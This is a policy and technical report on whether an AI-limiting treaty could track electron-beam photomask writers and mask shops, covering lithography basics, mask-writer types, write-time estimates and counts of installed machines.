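# Registering photomask writers and mask shops to verify limits on AI chip production

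## What is a photomask, and why might an AI treaty track the machines that make them?

A photomask, or mask, is a patterned plate that carries the design for one layer of a computer chip. A lithography machine called a scanner projects light through the mask, or reflects light off it, to print that layer onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Every advanced chip, including the processors that train and run large AI models, needs a complete set of masks before production can begin. Plants called mask shops make the masks and draw the finest patterns with electron-beam machines called mask writers.

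Several research groups want international agreements that limit the most powerful AI systems by controlling the chips they run on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats computing hardware as the main place to intervene. Such an agreement fails if a government can make AI chips in secret, so its members need a way to show one another that they are not doing so. Most published proposals focus on chip factories, or fabs, and the scanners inside them. Registering mask writers and mask shops would move the check one step earlier, to the production of the masks that scanners need to print chip patterns.

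### How a scanner prints a chip

A fab builds a chip one layer at a time. It lays a thin film over a silicon wafer and coats the film with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. The scanner projects the mask's pattern onto the resist, a developer washes part of the resist away, and the fab etches the film wherever resist no longer covers it. At some layers, the fab instead fires atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. Then it strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. The lowest layers become transistors and the upper ones become the wiring between them. An advanced chip goes through dozens of these cycles, and nearly every cycle has its own mask, so a single design needs a set of dozens of masks.

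A mask is about six inches (152 mm) square and a quarter of an inch thick. It carries the pattern at four times its printed size, and the scanner's optics shrink it during printing. The largest area that a standard scanner can print at once is 26 by 33 mm, which takes up 104 by 132 mm on the mask and leaves a margin for handling. A line 20 nanometers (nm, billionths of a meter) wide on the chip is therefore 80 nm wide on the mask. The enlargement makes the mask easier to draw, and the optics shrink any errors in the drawing too. After printing one rectangle, the scanner moves the wafer and prints the next, and it can use the same mask for many wafers.

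### DUV masks, EUV masks and multi-patterning

Two families of scanner print the fine layers of advanced chips. The relevant deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines pass 193 nm light through lenses. The immersion version, which prints finer features, adds a layer of purified water between the last lens and the wafer. A DUV mask works much like a photographic slide. It is a plate of very pure glass, and a thin patterned film on one side, usually chromium or a compound of molybdenum and silicon, blocks or weakens the light.

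Almost every known material absorbs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute think tank. Glass lenses and transparent glass masks do not work at that wavelength, so EUV scanners steer the light with mirrors, and the mask has to be a mirror too. It consists of around 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each pair about 7 nm thick, on a plate that barely expands when it warms, with a light-absorbing pattern on top. A speck buried in those layers can spoil the reflection above it, so an EUV mask can be defective before anyone writes the pattern on it. The scanners cost $150 million to $400 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

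Wavelength largely determines how fine a pattern one exposure can print. Engineers estimate the limit with a short formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of lines. The wavelength is λ, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the fab's process. Lower values are harder to achieve, and k₁ cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. An immersion scanner has an NA of 1.35, so with k₁ at a practical 0.28 the formula gives a half-pitch of about 40 nm. A standard EUV scanner has an NA of only 0.33, but its shorter wavelength gives a half-pitch of about 13 nm with k₁ at 0.32.

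A fab without EUV can get below the immersion limit by printing one layer in several exposures, which is called multi-patterning. If a layer needs lines 20 nm wide with gaps of 20 nm, the fab can split the pattern between two masks, each carrying every second line. Each exposure then prints lines that repeat every 80 nm, which an immersion scanner can manage. In another common method, the fab prints a coarse row of ridges, grows a film on both sides of each ridge, and then removes the ridges, leaving twice as many lines of film. This takes only one mask for the lines, but they come out as closed loops, and the fab usually needs more masks to cut them to shape.

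A treaty cannot simply count EUV machines, because multi-patterning lets chipmakers use DUV tools instead. AEI reports that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has used the technique to push DUV tools well past what a single exposure could achieve. Ball (2025) pointed out in testimony to the US House of Representatives that the same immersion machines can make both older 28 nm chips and near-cutting-edge 7 nm ones. (These "node" names label generations of manufacturing technology and no longer measure anything on the chip.) A producer without EUV scanners needs more masks for a comparable chip, and still needs an electron-beam writer to make the masks for the critical layers, which have the finest features. Keeping EUV scanners out of a country therefore makes its chipmakers depend more on mask shops.

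### From design to finished mask

Mask making starts when a chip designer finishes the layout and hands over a file that lists every shape on every layer. A handful of companies supply the layout software. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes enlisting three of them, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, to ensure that customers do not use their tools to violate an agreement. If the chip depends on multi-patterning, software also divides each fine layer among several masks at about this stage.

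The shapes would print badly if the mask shop copied them as drawn. Light spreads as it passes features close in size to its wavelength, so corners come out rounded, lines come out short, and a line's width depends on what is next to it. Correction software distorts the pattern in advance to cancel these errors. It shifts edges, adds small blocks at corners, and places extra bars beside isolated lines. These bars are too thin to print but wide enough to help the lines beside them print consistently. The corrected pattern can look quite unlike the circuit it will produce. The fab usually controls this step because the right correction depends on its scanners and resists.

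Other software then converts the corrected pattern into data for a particular mask writer. It breaks complex outlines into shapes the machine can draw and adjusts the electron dose from place to place, because electrons scatter inside the plate and expose resist outside the intended areas. The shop loads a mask blank, the coated but unpatterned plate, and the writer draws the pattern into the resist on the plate, which takes many hours for a critical layer. The shop then develops the resist, etches the pattern into the film beneath and cleans the plate.

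The shop then inspects the mask carefully, because the scanner repeats any flaw in every rectangle it prints. A large AI processor can fill nearly the whole printable area, and one bad defect may then ruin every chip made from that mask. Inspection machines compare the mask with the design data or, if the mask holds several copies of the same chip, compare one copy with another. Other instruments check the width and position of lines. To repair a defect, the shop typically uses a focused electron beam and a reactive gas to remove surplus material or deposit what is missing. It then inspects the mask again and scraps it if the repair has failed.

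The last step is to mount a pellicle, a thin protective film on a frame that holds it a few millimeters off the pattern. Dust that settles on the film is out of focus and does not print. EUV pellicles are hard to make because nearly every material absorbs EUV light, and fabs run some EUV masks without one. The finished mask then travels to the fab in a sealed box. The trip is short if the mask shop is "captive", meaning that a chipmaker owns it for its own use, but may be long if it is a "merchant" shop that sells to others.

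So a design passes through several programs and machines, some of which deliberately alter it, before it reaches a scanner. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys ways to check that nobody has compromised a chip at any stage from design through manufacturing, and concludes that no single technique protects well enough. That survey is about the integrity of chips, whereas inspectors enforcing a treaty that limits production would first have to establish whether a chip came from a known plant.

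### What a registry of scanners is for

In this report, a registry is a treaty list of declared machines or sites, with their owner, location and status, that inspectors can check. Nobody can mass-produce advanced chips without immersion or EUV scanners. If every such scanner is on the registry, and every listed scanner is in a monitored fab, then no advanced chips are coming from anywhere else, and the inspectors' count of output is the world's total.

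Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, worked this out in most detail, as a hypothetical case and expressly not as a policy recommendation. States would tell an international organization where their cutting-edge AI chips are and, separately, where the machines that make such chips are, with technical specifications and unique identifiers. Baker considered three ways a state might cheat. It could declare its machines but under-report their output, which inspectors could counter with instruments on the machines, checks on purchases of materials and monitoring of everything that leaves the site. It could hide an extra machine inside a declared fab, in which case inspectors would search for it and compare the building with its declared layout. Or it could build a whole fab in secret. To detect that, Baker relied on satellites and other national intelligence,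 suppliers' sales records, and challenge inspections (visits to resolve suspicions about a particular site). The list gives inspectors a baseline, so that a machine in the wrong place counts as evidence of a violation, but they need these other methods to detect the cheating.

Immersion scanners are dual-use machines that can print 28 nm chips as well as 7 nm ones, so knowing a scanner's location does not show what it is printing. A registry limited to EUV scanners would not cover 7 nm chips made on immersion scanners. Adding immersion scanners would mean tracking many more machines, many of them used for work irrelevant to an AI treaty.

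The proposal to register mask writers is meant to address that difficulty. A treaty body would list every machine able to write masks for critical layers, along with the mask shops that run them, and inspectors would visit the shops. Very few companies build these machines, and there are far fewer of them than there are scanners. EUV and immersion lithography both depend on mask writers, so a single list would apply to both.

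The main doubt about a registry of mask writers is that it has less room for error than a registry of scanners. One unregistered writer might supply several hidden production lines, because its masks last for a great many wafers and a person could carry them by hand, whereas an unregistered scanner can print only as many wafers as its working hours allow. The hidden lines would still need scanners to use the masks, which limits the damage. In the nuclear record that Baker reviewed, the original inspection system under the Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although in each case outsiders discovered the weapons program, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a bomb. International inspectors have investigated secret nuclear sites in four countries, and in three of them the leads came mainly or entirely from intelligence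 agencies.

### What published treaty proposals would monitor

The fullest draft treaty text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in California. Its article on production would have a technical body monitor chip plants and "key inputs to chip production", with the stated aim of preventing unmonitored supply chains. The commentary suggests starting with the production of logic chips (the main processors) and high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that AI chips need), packaging, testing and server assembly, and EUV machines. Any plant that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

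The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Sales of AI chips between members would carry a presumption of approval, but equipment transfers would need the consent of every member of an executive council, which would start with only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that the difference is justified because an AI chip is useful for a few years, while a production line can make chips for many, and because a state might join, build up its industry under the treaty and then leave.

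The draft does not make clear whether these rules would cover mask writers. It defines AI chip manufacturing equipment as equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips, and its examples include lithography, etch and metrology tools. A mask writer makes photomasks, which are then used to fabricate chips, so a lawyer could argue either way. The draft leaves the complete list to an annex that nobody has written, so negotiators could add mask writers without changing the structure of the agreement.

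Other proposals sketch similar measures more briefly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a "supply chain registry" in which key parts of the industry declare their production facilities, with membership based on a thorough study of current bottlenecks. They also propose that intelligence agencies and an international body track major items "from raw materials to EUV machines", which they rate as moderately feasible within one to three years. Barnett and colleagues mention restricting EUV machines and silicon wafers. They see no technical obstacle to monitoring for new fab construction, but expect that controlling equipment and materials would take significant effort. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) focuses on the fabs themselves and proposes continuous monitoring and checks on samples of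 chips, possibly partway through production.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Six would track chip production and three would inspect fabs, but only two include export controls on fab equipment. The paper's table somewhat understates the interest in equipment because it has no row for a standing register of machines, and so leaves out the tracking that Scher and Thiergart describe. The field is also small. Scher is an author of three of the works described here and Koopmanschap of two, so agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it would be if they were written independently.

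Koopmanschap and Barten also give a reason to think that tracking equipment is not urgent. They argue that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because such plants are too complex and too large, and they expect this to remain true for the coming years. As algorithms improve, however, developers need less computing power for a given capability, so the compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, has to come down. A violator then needs fewer or simpler chips, which makes a small secret fab more plausible. They suggest that tracking chipmaking equipment alongside chips would help at that point. Even so, they expect inspectors to start missing hidden data centers before they miss hidden fabs, because fabs are larger and so harder to hide. They offer no calculation to support their claim about covert fabs, although the case for or against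 any equipment registry depends on it more than on any other assumption. If they are right, a registry of mask writers is something to prepare now for use later.

This literature barely mentions masks themselves. They do not appear in the draft agreement's production articles, the eight-proposal comparison, or Baker's scheme for declaring chipmaking machines. The exception is one of the eight proposals, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which calls for an international register of components critical to frontier chips. The register's second tier includes "EUV photomasks (reticles), blanks, and pellicles", along with specialty gases and resists. Barcodes or radio tags, audits, and visits to suppliers and fabs would track the listed items.

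The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues is close to a mask registry but differs in two ways. First, its list covers only EUV masks, and the top tier includes EUV scanners but no immersion machines, so it doesn't cover the multi-patterning route to 7 nm chips. They present the list as a set of examples, so this gap is easy to fix. Second, and more fundamentally, the proposal would track masks without listing the writers or mask shops that make them, so a mask from an undeclared writer would never be tagged.

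## Which machines can write the masks for an AI chip?

Mask shops use three kinds of mask writer. Laser writers draw with light, variable-shaped-beam (VSB) writers draw with a single electron beam that changes shape, and multi-beam writers draw with hundreds of thousands of tiny electron beams at once. VSB writers can make the masks for 7 nm chips printed on immersion scanners. A treaty registry limited to multi-beam writers, which are the newest and most capable, would be the shortest and easiest to maintain, but omitting VSB writers would leave a large gap.

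### Laser writers

A laser writer works somewhat like an office laser printer. In a typical machine, optics split a laser into a row of beams, and a modulator switches each beam on and off as the row sweeps across the mask blank. The stage then moves the blank so the machine can draw the next strip. Focused light cannot form a spot much smaller than its wavelength, so these machines suit patterns whose features are hundreds of nanometers wide on the mask.

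Laser writers usually pattern the larger features and non-critical layers, and electron-beam writers pattern the smallest features (*Next-Gen Mask Writer Race Begins*, a 2017 Semiconductor Engineering article). Because most layers of most chips are coarse, laser writers typically produce most of the world's masks each year, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest.

Chipmakers used laser writers for a smaller share of their mask writing as features shrank. *Mask Data Processing in the Era of Multibeam Writers* (Abboud, Asturias and colleagues, 2015), an account from Intel's mask operation, reported that development of laser writers had stopped at around the 32 nm generation. Multi-patterning then moved more layers to electron-beam writers, because the masks that share a layer must align very closely and electron-beam writers place features more accurately.

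A registry could probably leave out laser writers. A hidden mask shop could not make the critical-layer masks for an AI chip with laser writers alone, and if it had an electron-beam writer, it could use that for the coarse masks too, although writing them would take somewhat longer.

### Variable-shaped-beam writers

Until the early 2000s, most electron-beam mask writers swept a single small spot across the plate, and some laboratory machines still do. A VSB writer is faster because it can expose a whole rectangle at once. *Methods for analyzing and compensating for systematic mask CD errors* (Semiconductor Digest, 2006), by three engineers from the mask maker Toppan, explains how it works. A beam of 50-kiloelectronvolt (keV) electrons illuminates two shaped openings, one above the other. Deflectors shift the image of the upper opening across the lower one, and only electrons that pass through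 the overlap continue. Changing the overlap changes the size and proportions of the beam, which can be a rectangle or a triangle. Lenses project this shape onto the resist for long enough to deliver the required dose. The machine then switches the beam off, sets the next shape and position, and fires again.

Each exposure is a "shot". The Toppan engineers put a critical mask for a 65 nm chip at 1 billion to 10 billion shots, none of them much larger than 2 micrometers square. A simple formula gives the approximate time to write a mask:

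VSB write time ≈ N × (D / J + t)

N is the number of shots. D is the dose, the electric charge the resist needs per unit of area, and J is the current density, the rate at which the beam delivers charge per unit of area. D/J is therefore the length of one exposure. t is the settling time, the pause between shots while the electronics stabilize. *Variable shaped beam writing throughput at the 45nm node and beyond* (Sowers, Shumway and colleagues, 2006) models write times from the same quantities.

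The EBM-9500, for example, is a VSB writer from the Japanese company NuFlare with a current density of 1,200 amperes per square centimeter. With a resist that needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimeter (µC/cm²), one exposure lasts 83 nanoseconds. If we assume that settling takes another 100 nanoseconds, which is not a published specification, a mask with 200 billion shots takes 200 billion × 183 nanoseconds, or about 10.2 hours. The total would be 7.4 hours if settling takes 50 nanoseconds and 15.7 hours if it takes 200.

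The Toppan figures allow a rough check of the formula. Ten billion shots of 1 to 2 microseconds each take 2.8 to 5.6 hours of exposure, while the engineers reported total write times of 3 to 12 hours. Settling, stage movement and repeated passes over the plate plausibly account for the difference. The formula gives the right order of magnitude but is not precise enough to audit a particular machine's logbook.

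Write time increases linearly with N, so a mask with 600 billion shots would take 31 hours on the same assumptions. Shot counts rise when chipmakers shrink their designs, because more features fit in the same area, and when correction software adds small blocks and bars to the pattern. Curves increase the count even more because a VSB writer can't make curved shots. It builds a curve as a staircase of small rectangles, and a smoother curve needs more of them.

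NuFlare held write times down for a decade by raising the current density from 70 amperes per square centimeter in 2006 to 1,200 in 2017. Semiconductor Engineering described the 2017 level as the physical limit. Even without that limit, further increases would have saved less and less time, because the machine would still have to pause between shots. In the example above, doubling the current density again would cut the write time by only about 23%.

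By 2017, long write times were becoming a problem. Semiconductor Engineering cited an industry survey with a mean VSB write time of 6.8 hours, but the longest times mask makers reported ranged from 14 to 60 hours. Mask shops generally dislike write times over 24 hours because a long write ties up an expensive machine and leaves more time for something to go wrong, so fewer masks are usable.

### Multi-beam writers

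Multi-beam writers sweep small spots over the whole plate, as older writers did, but use enough spots to make the method fast. The Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication developed the design that the industry adopted. A single source emits electrons, and a lens system spreads them into a wide parallel beam with an energy of 5 keV. The beam hits an aperture plate with 512 rows of 512 holes, which splits it into 262,144 narrow beams.

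Each beam then passes through its own opening in a switching chip, a part that wears out with use. When the chip applies a voltage to the electrodes beside an opening, the beam bends slightly and hits a stopping plate lower in the column. Otherwise, it continues straight to the mask. The projection optics accelerate the remaining electrons to 50 keV and shrink the array of beams 200-fold, from about 16 millimeters across to 82 micrometers.

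Each beam is 20 nm square on the mask, and neighboring beams land about 160 nm apart, so at any instant the array covers only one sixty-fourth of its field. The stage moves the mask blank under the beams while a deflector shifts the array, and together they fill the gaps. Several beams pass over each point, and each contributes part of the dose. The machine can also deliver a partial dose at the edge of a shape, which moves the edge by less than the width of a beam. Abboud and colleagues simulated this with 20 nm beams on a 5 nm grid and 16 dose levels at each grid point. A slanted or curved edge takes no more time to write than a straight one, because in both cases the machine just sets a dose for each point.

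Write time therefore depends on the area and the dose and hardly at all on the pattern. The minimum is:

multi-beam write time ≥ A × D / I

A is the area of the pattern, D is the dose as before, and I is the total current with every beam on. Blank regions save no time, because the array still has to travel over them with its beams off.

*MBMW-101* (Klein and Platzgummer, 2016) gives a maximum current density of 1 ampere per square centimeter and a total current of up to 1 microampere for IMS's first commercial model. The two figures agree, because the model's 262,144 beams, each 20 nm square, have a combined area of about a millionth of a square centimeter. The largest standard pattern, 104 by 132 mm, covers 137 cm². At a dose of 100 µC/cm², it needs 13,700 microcoulombs, which a current of 1 microampere delivers in 13,700 seconds, or 3.8 hours.

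Real machines take longer than the formula's minimum. Klein and Platzgummer reported just under 10 hours for a pattern of 100 by 130 mm, for which the formula gives 3.6 hours. Part of the gap comes from moving data. An earlier version of the machine with the same beams needed 15 hours until IMS installed electronics that could feed in the pattern ten times faster. NuFlare's MBM-2000PLUS has about twice the beam current but still takes 8.7 hours with a resist that needs 150 µC/cm². Estimates of a hidden writer's output should therefore start from about 10 hours per mask, not the theoretical minimum.

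The dose has gone up over time because electrons arrive at random. A small spot will sometimes get a few more or fewer than intended, which makes the edges of the pattern rough. At 10 µC/cm², a 20 nm square receives about 250 electrons, and the count typically varies by 6%. At 100 µC/cm², it receives about 2,500 and the variation falls to 2%. SPIE's *A multibeam mask writer for nodes of 11nm or less*, an article about the IMS machine, put the necessary dose at around 50 µC/cm² for chips with a half-pitch of 11 nm and around 100 for 6 nm.

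A multi-beam writer with a current density of 1 ampere per square centimeter can write fine patterns faster than a VSB writer with 1,200, because the VSB beam carries less total current when its shots are small. A VSB shot 100 nm square carries 0.12 microamperes and one 50 nm square carries 0.03, while a multi-beam writer has 1 microampere available whatever the pattern.

VSB writers are still faster for simple masks. Matsumoto, Inoue and colleagues estimated in *Multi-beam mask writer MBM-1000 and its application field* (2016) that NuFlare's multi-beam design would be faster than a VSB writer above 200 billion shots per pass with resists that need more than 75 µC/cm². That fits the worked example, in which a VSB writer took about 10 hours for 200 billion shots, although the match depends partly on the assumed settling time. A NuFlare director told Semiconductor Engineering in 2017 that the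 crossover was nearer 300 billion shots. The chief executive of IMS said that multi-beam writing made no sense for masks that took less than 10 hours on a VSB machine. Their broad agreement is somewhat more credible because NuFlare sells both kinds of writer, while IMS sells only multi-beam ones.

Inspectors could use the two formulas to estimate a multi-beam writer's maximum output from its running hours and the dose it uses. For a VSB writer, they would also need to know how complex the patterns were, and mask shops treat that information as confidential.

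### The models a registry would list

IMS built a proof-of-concept machine in 2012 that could write only small test areas. Its first full machine, the Alpha tool, followed in 2013 or 2014 (IMS has given both dates), and two customers received Beta tools in 2015. Commercial sales began in 2016. These are the main models since then:

| Model | Maker | Released | Beams | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
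| MBMW-101 | IMS | 2016 | 262,144 | 7 nm chips |
| MBMW-201 | IMS | 2019 | about 260,000 | EUV masks for 7 to 3 nm chips |
| MBM-2000 | NuFlare | 2021 | about 250,000 | 3 nm chips |
| MBM-2000PLUS | NuFlare | 2022 | about 250,000 | development of 2 nm chips |
| MBMW-301 | IMS | 2023 | nearly 600,000 | 2 nm chips and beyond |
| MBM-3000 | NuFlare | 2023 | about 500,000 | 2 nm chips |
| MBM-4000 | NuFlare | 2025 | 500,000 | 1.4 nm chips |

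The IMS presentation *MBMW-301* (2023) also lists the MBMW-261, a 2022 refinement of the MBMW-201. The MBMW-301 doubled the current density of the MBMW-201 and tripled its data rate. PR Times' *Received Excellence Award at 'Semiconductor of the Year 2026'* (2026) gives a positioning accuracy of 1.1 nm for NuFlare's latest machine. NuFlare uses much the same layout as IMS but accelerates the electrons to their full 50 keV before they reach the aperture plate.

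Published dates would be a poor basis for a registry. IMS says NuFlare entered the market in 2022, and NuFlare dates the MBM-2000 to 2021, but Semiconductor Engineering reported that NuFlare had shipped an initial multi-beam machine in 2017. IMS's two Beta tools reached customers a year before the model's official introduction. Inspectors would need the makers' delivery records by serial number, including prototypes and test machines.

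Both companies now also sell multi-beam writers for less advanced work. IMS released the MBMW-100 Flex in 2023 for chips from 32 nm down to 10 nm and quotes write times of 3 to 5 hours. Semiconductor Digest reported that Europe's first multi-beam writer, a Flex, was installed in Dresden. Its owners expect it to write complex masks in 7 to 12 hours instead of several days. Machines like the Flex make having multiple beams a weaker sign that a writer is used for advanced chips. Multi-beam purchases are also likely to keep rising. The eBeam Initiative (2025), an industry group, found that 88% of the experts it surveyed expected more of them over the following three years.

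### Which masks need which writer

EUV masks carry the finest patterns. At the scanners' resolution limits, the finest lines are about 52 nm wide on a standard EUV mask and 160 nm on an immersion mask. An EUV mask also usually holds a complete layer that multi-patterning would divide among several masks, so its shot count is high. Its stack of mirror layers scatters electrons more broadly than plain glass does, which makes the dose harder to control.

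Multi-beam writers now write the masks for AI chips in commercial production. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Luminary Panel Sees Multi-Beam Mask Writers And Curvilinear Masks Key To 193i* (2024), Glen Scheid, operations manager at the memory maker Micron's mask center, said there was no doubt about it. In the *12th eBeam initiative survey* (Fujimura and Willis, 2024), 95% of the industry experts who responded thought EUV masks needed multi-beam writers.

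"Needed" here means needed to run a business. In 2017 the head of mask technology at Intel's mask operation told Semiconductor Engineering that a VSB writer could make an EUV mask but would take a long time. A mask specialist at GlobalFoundries considered multi-beam writing helpful but not absolutely necessary for EUV masks at 7 nm. He or she expected it to become necessary at 5 nm, partly because 5 nm masks would need assist bars only 30 nm wide, which 7 nm masks would not need. A violator with an EUV scanner and a good VSB writer could therefore probably make 7 nm chips, slowly, but this route looks much less promising at 5 nm and below.

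VSB writers are enough for immersion masks in most cases. In *Electron beam mask writer EBM-9500 for logic 7nm node generation*, Matsui, Kamikubo and colleagues (2016) presented a VSB machine that NuFlare designed for this purpose. They expected immersion lithography with multi-patterning to remain the main method for most layers of a 7 nm chip. They also expected shot counts on the less critical layers to stay stable, because immersion optics limit how fine the pattern can get. In 2017, the chief executive of D2S, which supplies software and computers for mask making, said that people in the industry generally thought VSB was sufficient for immersion masks.

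Multi-patterning shortens the time a VSB writer needs for each mask by spreading a layer's shots over several masks. Abboud and colleagues compared real multi-patterned masks with simulated single masks for the same layers and found that splitting the pattern cut the highest shot count on any one mask by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Under the assumptions used earlier, a layer that would take 31 hours to write as one mask of 600 billion shots could be split into masks that take at most 10 to 12 hours each.

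The extra masks increase the total writing time. Abboud and colleagues predicted that, with existing methods, a mask shop would need about ten times as many electron-beam writers at the 5 nm generation as at 32 nm to deliver mask sets equally fast. A secret immersion line would have some of the same need for more writers, though it would not have to meet commercial delivery times.

### Testing a registry of multi-beam writers alone

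On this evidence, a state could make the critical masks for a 7 nm AI chip without owning a multi-beam writer, and a registry that covered only multi-beam machines would not detect it. There are two points against this conclusion.

Matsui and colleagues had a VSB machine to sell, but even they made an exception for the hardest layers. They expected shot counts on those layers to rise explosively and said the industry hoped multi-beam writers would handle them. If even one layer of a 7 nm chip required a multi-beam writer, a multi-beam registry would still catch the whole mask set. But Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2017 that VSB writers could generally handle the most advanced optical and EUV masks, including 7 nm optical masks with aggressive corrections and curved shapes, although writing them took a long time.

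By 2024, according to Scheid, mask shops had also begun using multi-beam writers for some high-end immersion layers, particularly those with curved patterns. These patterns come from inverse lithography technology, software that works back from the desired result on the wafer to the mask that would best produce it. Curved masks better tolerate small errors in the scanner's focus and exposure, so more of the printed chips work. Micron uses them to postpone moving some layers to EUV.

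Curved patterns are an improvement, but they are not required. A producer without a multi-beam writer could approximate the curves with small rectangles or keep to conventional corrections, and accept longer write times and probably more faulty chips. Mask shops limit write times to 24 hours for commercial reasons. A government that needed only a few mask sets for a secret program could let a writer run for 60 hours, as some mask makers reported doing in 2017, and scrap the masks that failed.

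So the conclusion holds for 7 nm chips, and a registry meant to cover them has to include VSB writers. That makes the list longer and raises the harder question of which older machines to include. Current density is an obvious criterion because makers publish it, but a machine with a much lower density may still be fast enough. NuFlare's earlier EBM-8000 has a current density of 400 amperes per square centimeter, a third of the EBM-9500's. With the same assumed settling time, it would write the mask with 200 billion shots in 19 hours instead of 10, a delay that would hardly stop anyone.

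A better criterion would be how accurately a machine places features on the mask, since multi-patterning fails if the masks for one layer do not align. The immersion limit is the same for 10 nm and 7 nm chips, so the lines on a single mask need not get much finer from one generation to the next, but the alignment between masks has to improve. The MBMW-100 Flex might therefore be able to write some masks for 7 nm immersion chips, even though IMS markets it for 10 nm and above. A registry based on measured placement accuracy rather than marketing labels would avoid misclassifying such a machine.

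The number of VSB machines will fall slowly as they age. At the 2024 panel, Naoya Hayashi of the Japanese mask maker DNP said that some VSB writers were reaching the end of their service lives and that both multi-beam suppliers were working on replacements. Mask makers were also trying to move some of the older VSB work to advanced laser writers, which Hayashi called a complex procedure. Somebody could repair a retired machine or strip it for parts, so a registry would need to record what happens to writers after a mask shop stops using them.

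### Larger masks

The industry is also planning the first change of mask size in decades, which would let a registry start with a clean list. The reason is a new kind of EUV scanner called High-NA, with a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33. It prints finer lines, but its optics shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other, so a standard mask fills only half the usual area on the wafer, 26 by 16.5 mm. TechSpot notes that many large AI processors no longer fit in one exposure. Designers have to rearrange the chip or print it in two halves and join them, a process called stitching.

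A mask twice as long would restore the full area. High-NA scanners could then print chips of up to about 800 square millimeters in one exposure, roughly the same as today's EUV machines, according to All About Industries' *Larger Masks Are Expected to Pave the Way for High-NA EUV*. Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reports that larger masks could raise chip production on the new scanners by 40%.

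On September 8, 2026, ASML (2026) and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced an initiative to introduce 12-inch masks. They aim to have a pilot line for the masks by 2031 and scanners that use them ready for production by 2033. TSMC intends to begin mass production with High-NA in 2030, and chipmakers will use 6-inch masks until the larger ones are ready. In a separate statement the same day, ASML (2026) and Samsung said that Samsung would join the initiative. ASML (2026) and Intel said in a third statement that the new format is 6 by 12 inches and that Intel has promoted larger masks for more than three years. Intel already uses High-NA scanners with 6-inch masks for selected layers of a laptop processor.

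The three announcements cover developing standards, mask technologies and infrastructure with suppliers, but none names a company that will build writers for the new masks. According to IMS Nanofabrication's *IMS and JEOL Partner to Provide World's First Production Multi-Beam Mask Writer*, IMS supplies the electron optics and the Japanese company JEOL supplies a vacuum stage for 6-inch blanks. A plate twice as long needs a new or adapted machine with a larger stage, a larger vacuum chamber and a different loading system, although the electron optics might be reusable. The patterned area doubles to about 275 cm², so unless engineers also raise the beam current, the 3.8-hour minimum write time in the earlier example becomes 7.6 hours.

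If the suppliers build new machines, a treaty body could register every one from its first delivery, before any could go missing. The first machines would have to exist before the 2031 pilot line, and prototypes even earlier, so the rules would need to be in place within a few years. The rules would have to define these machines by their electron beam as well as their plate size, because laser writers for display screens already handle much larger plates. They would also have to cover conversions. IMS turned its Beta tools into full commercial models at customers' sites in 2016, and a supplier might rebuild an existing writer for larger masks in a similar way.

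A registry of this kind would still cover only a small part of the problem. Immersion and standard EUV scanners use 6-inch masks, and High-NA scanners can use them too, so a violator would not need to buy one of the new writers.

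## How many mask writers and mask shops are there, and how many scanners?

At the end of 2025, chipmakers had roughly 320 EUV scanners and 1,550 to 1,750 immersion scanners. Mask shops had perhaps 100 multi-beam writers and 250 to 370 VSB writers. The scanner figures rest mainly on ASML's published numbers. The makers of mask writers do not seem to publish totals, so the writer figures are estimates from old survey data and market research. They could easily be off by half.

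If the estimates are about right, there are four to seven times as many EUV and immersion scanners as electron-beam mask writers. Writers would be easier to register, but the advantage is smaller than you might expect from how few vendors there are.

### EUV scanners

ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners, so its shipments are the world's total. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), an ASML conference presentation, lists shipments of 26 machines in 2019, 32 in 2020, 42 in 2021 and 54 in 2022. It also gives a running total of 163, apparently as of the third quarter of 2022. Tom's Hardware reports 44 shipments for 2024 and 48 for 2025.

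That leaves gaps for the last quarter of 2022 and all of 2023. At the average rate for 2022, ASML would have shipped about 14 machines in that quarter. For 2023, 49 is a reasonable guess because it is midway between the totals for 2022 and 2024. The total is then 163 + 14 + 49 + 44 + 48 = 318. If the running total dates from one quarter earlier or later, this changes by about 14, and chipmakers may have retired a few of the earliest machines. A range of 300 to 335 covers most of this uncertainty.

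ASML expected to ship about 65 standard EUV scanners in 2026, according to StatementDog's transcript of ASML's second-quarter earnings call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). That would bring the total to about 380 by the end of the year. Bits&Chips reported in September 2026 that ten High-NA machines were running at four customers and that ASML was shipping or installing three more.

### Immersion scanners and other DUV machines

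ASML had more than 1,300 immersion scanners installed as of November 2024, according to *DUV 產品和商業機會*, an investor day presentation by the head of its DUV business (Boom, 2024). It sold 39 in the last quarter of 2024 (ASML, 2025), probably about half of them after the presentation. Adding that half and the 131 shipped in 2025 brings the total to about 1,450. Another year at the 2025 pace would bring it close to 1,600 by the end of 2026.

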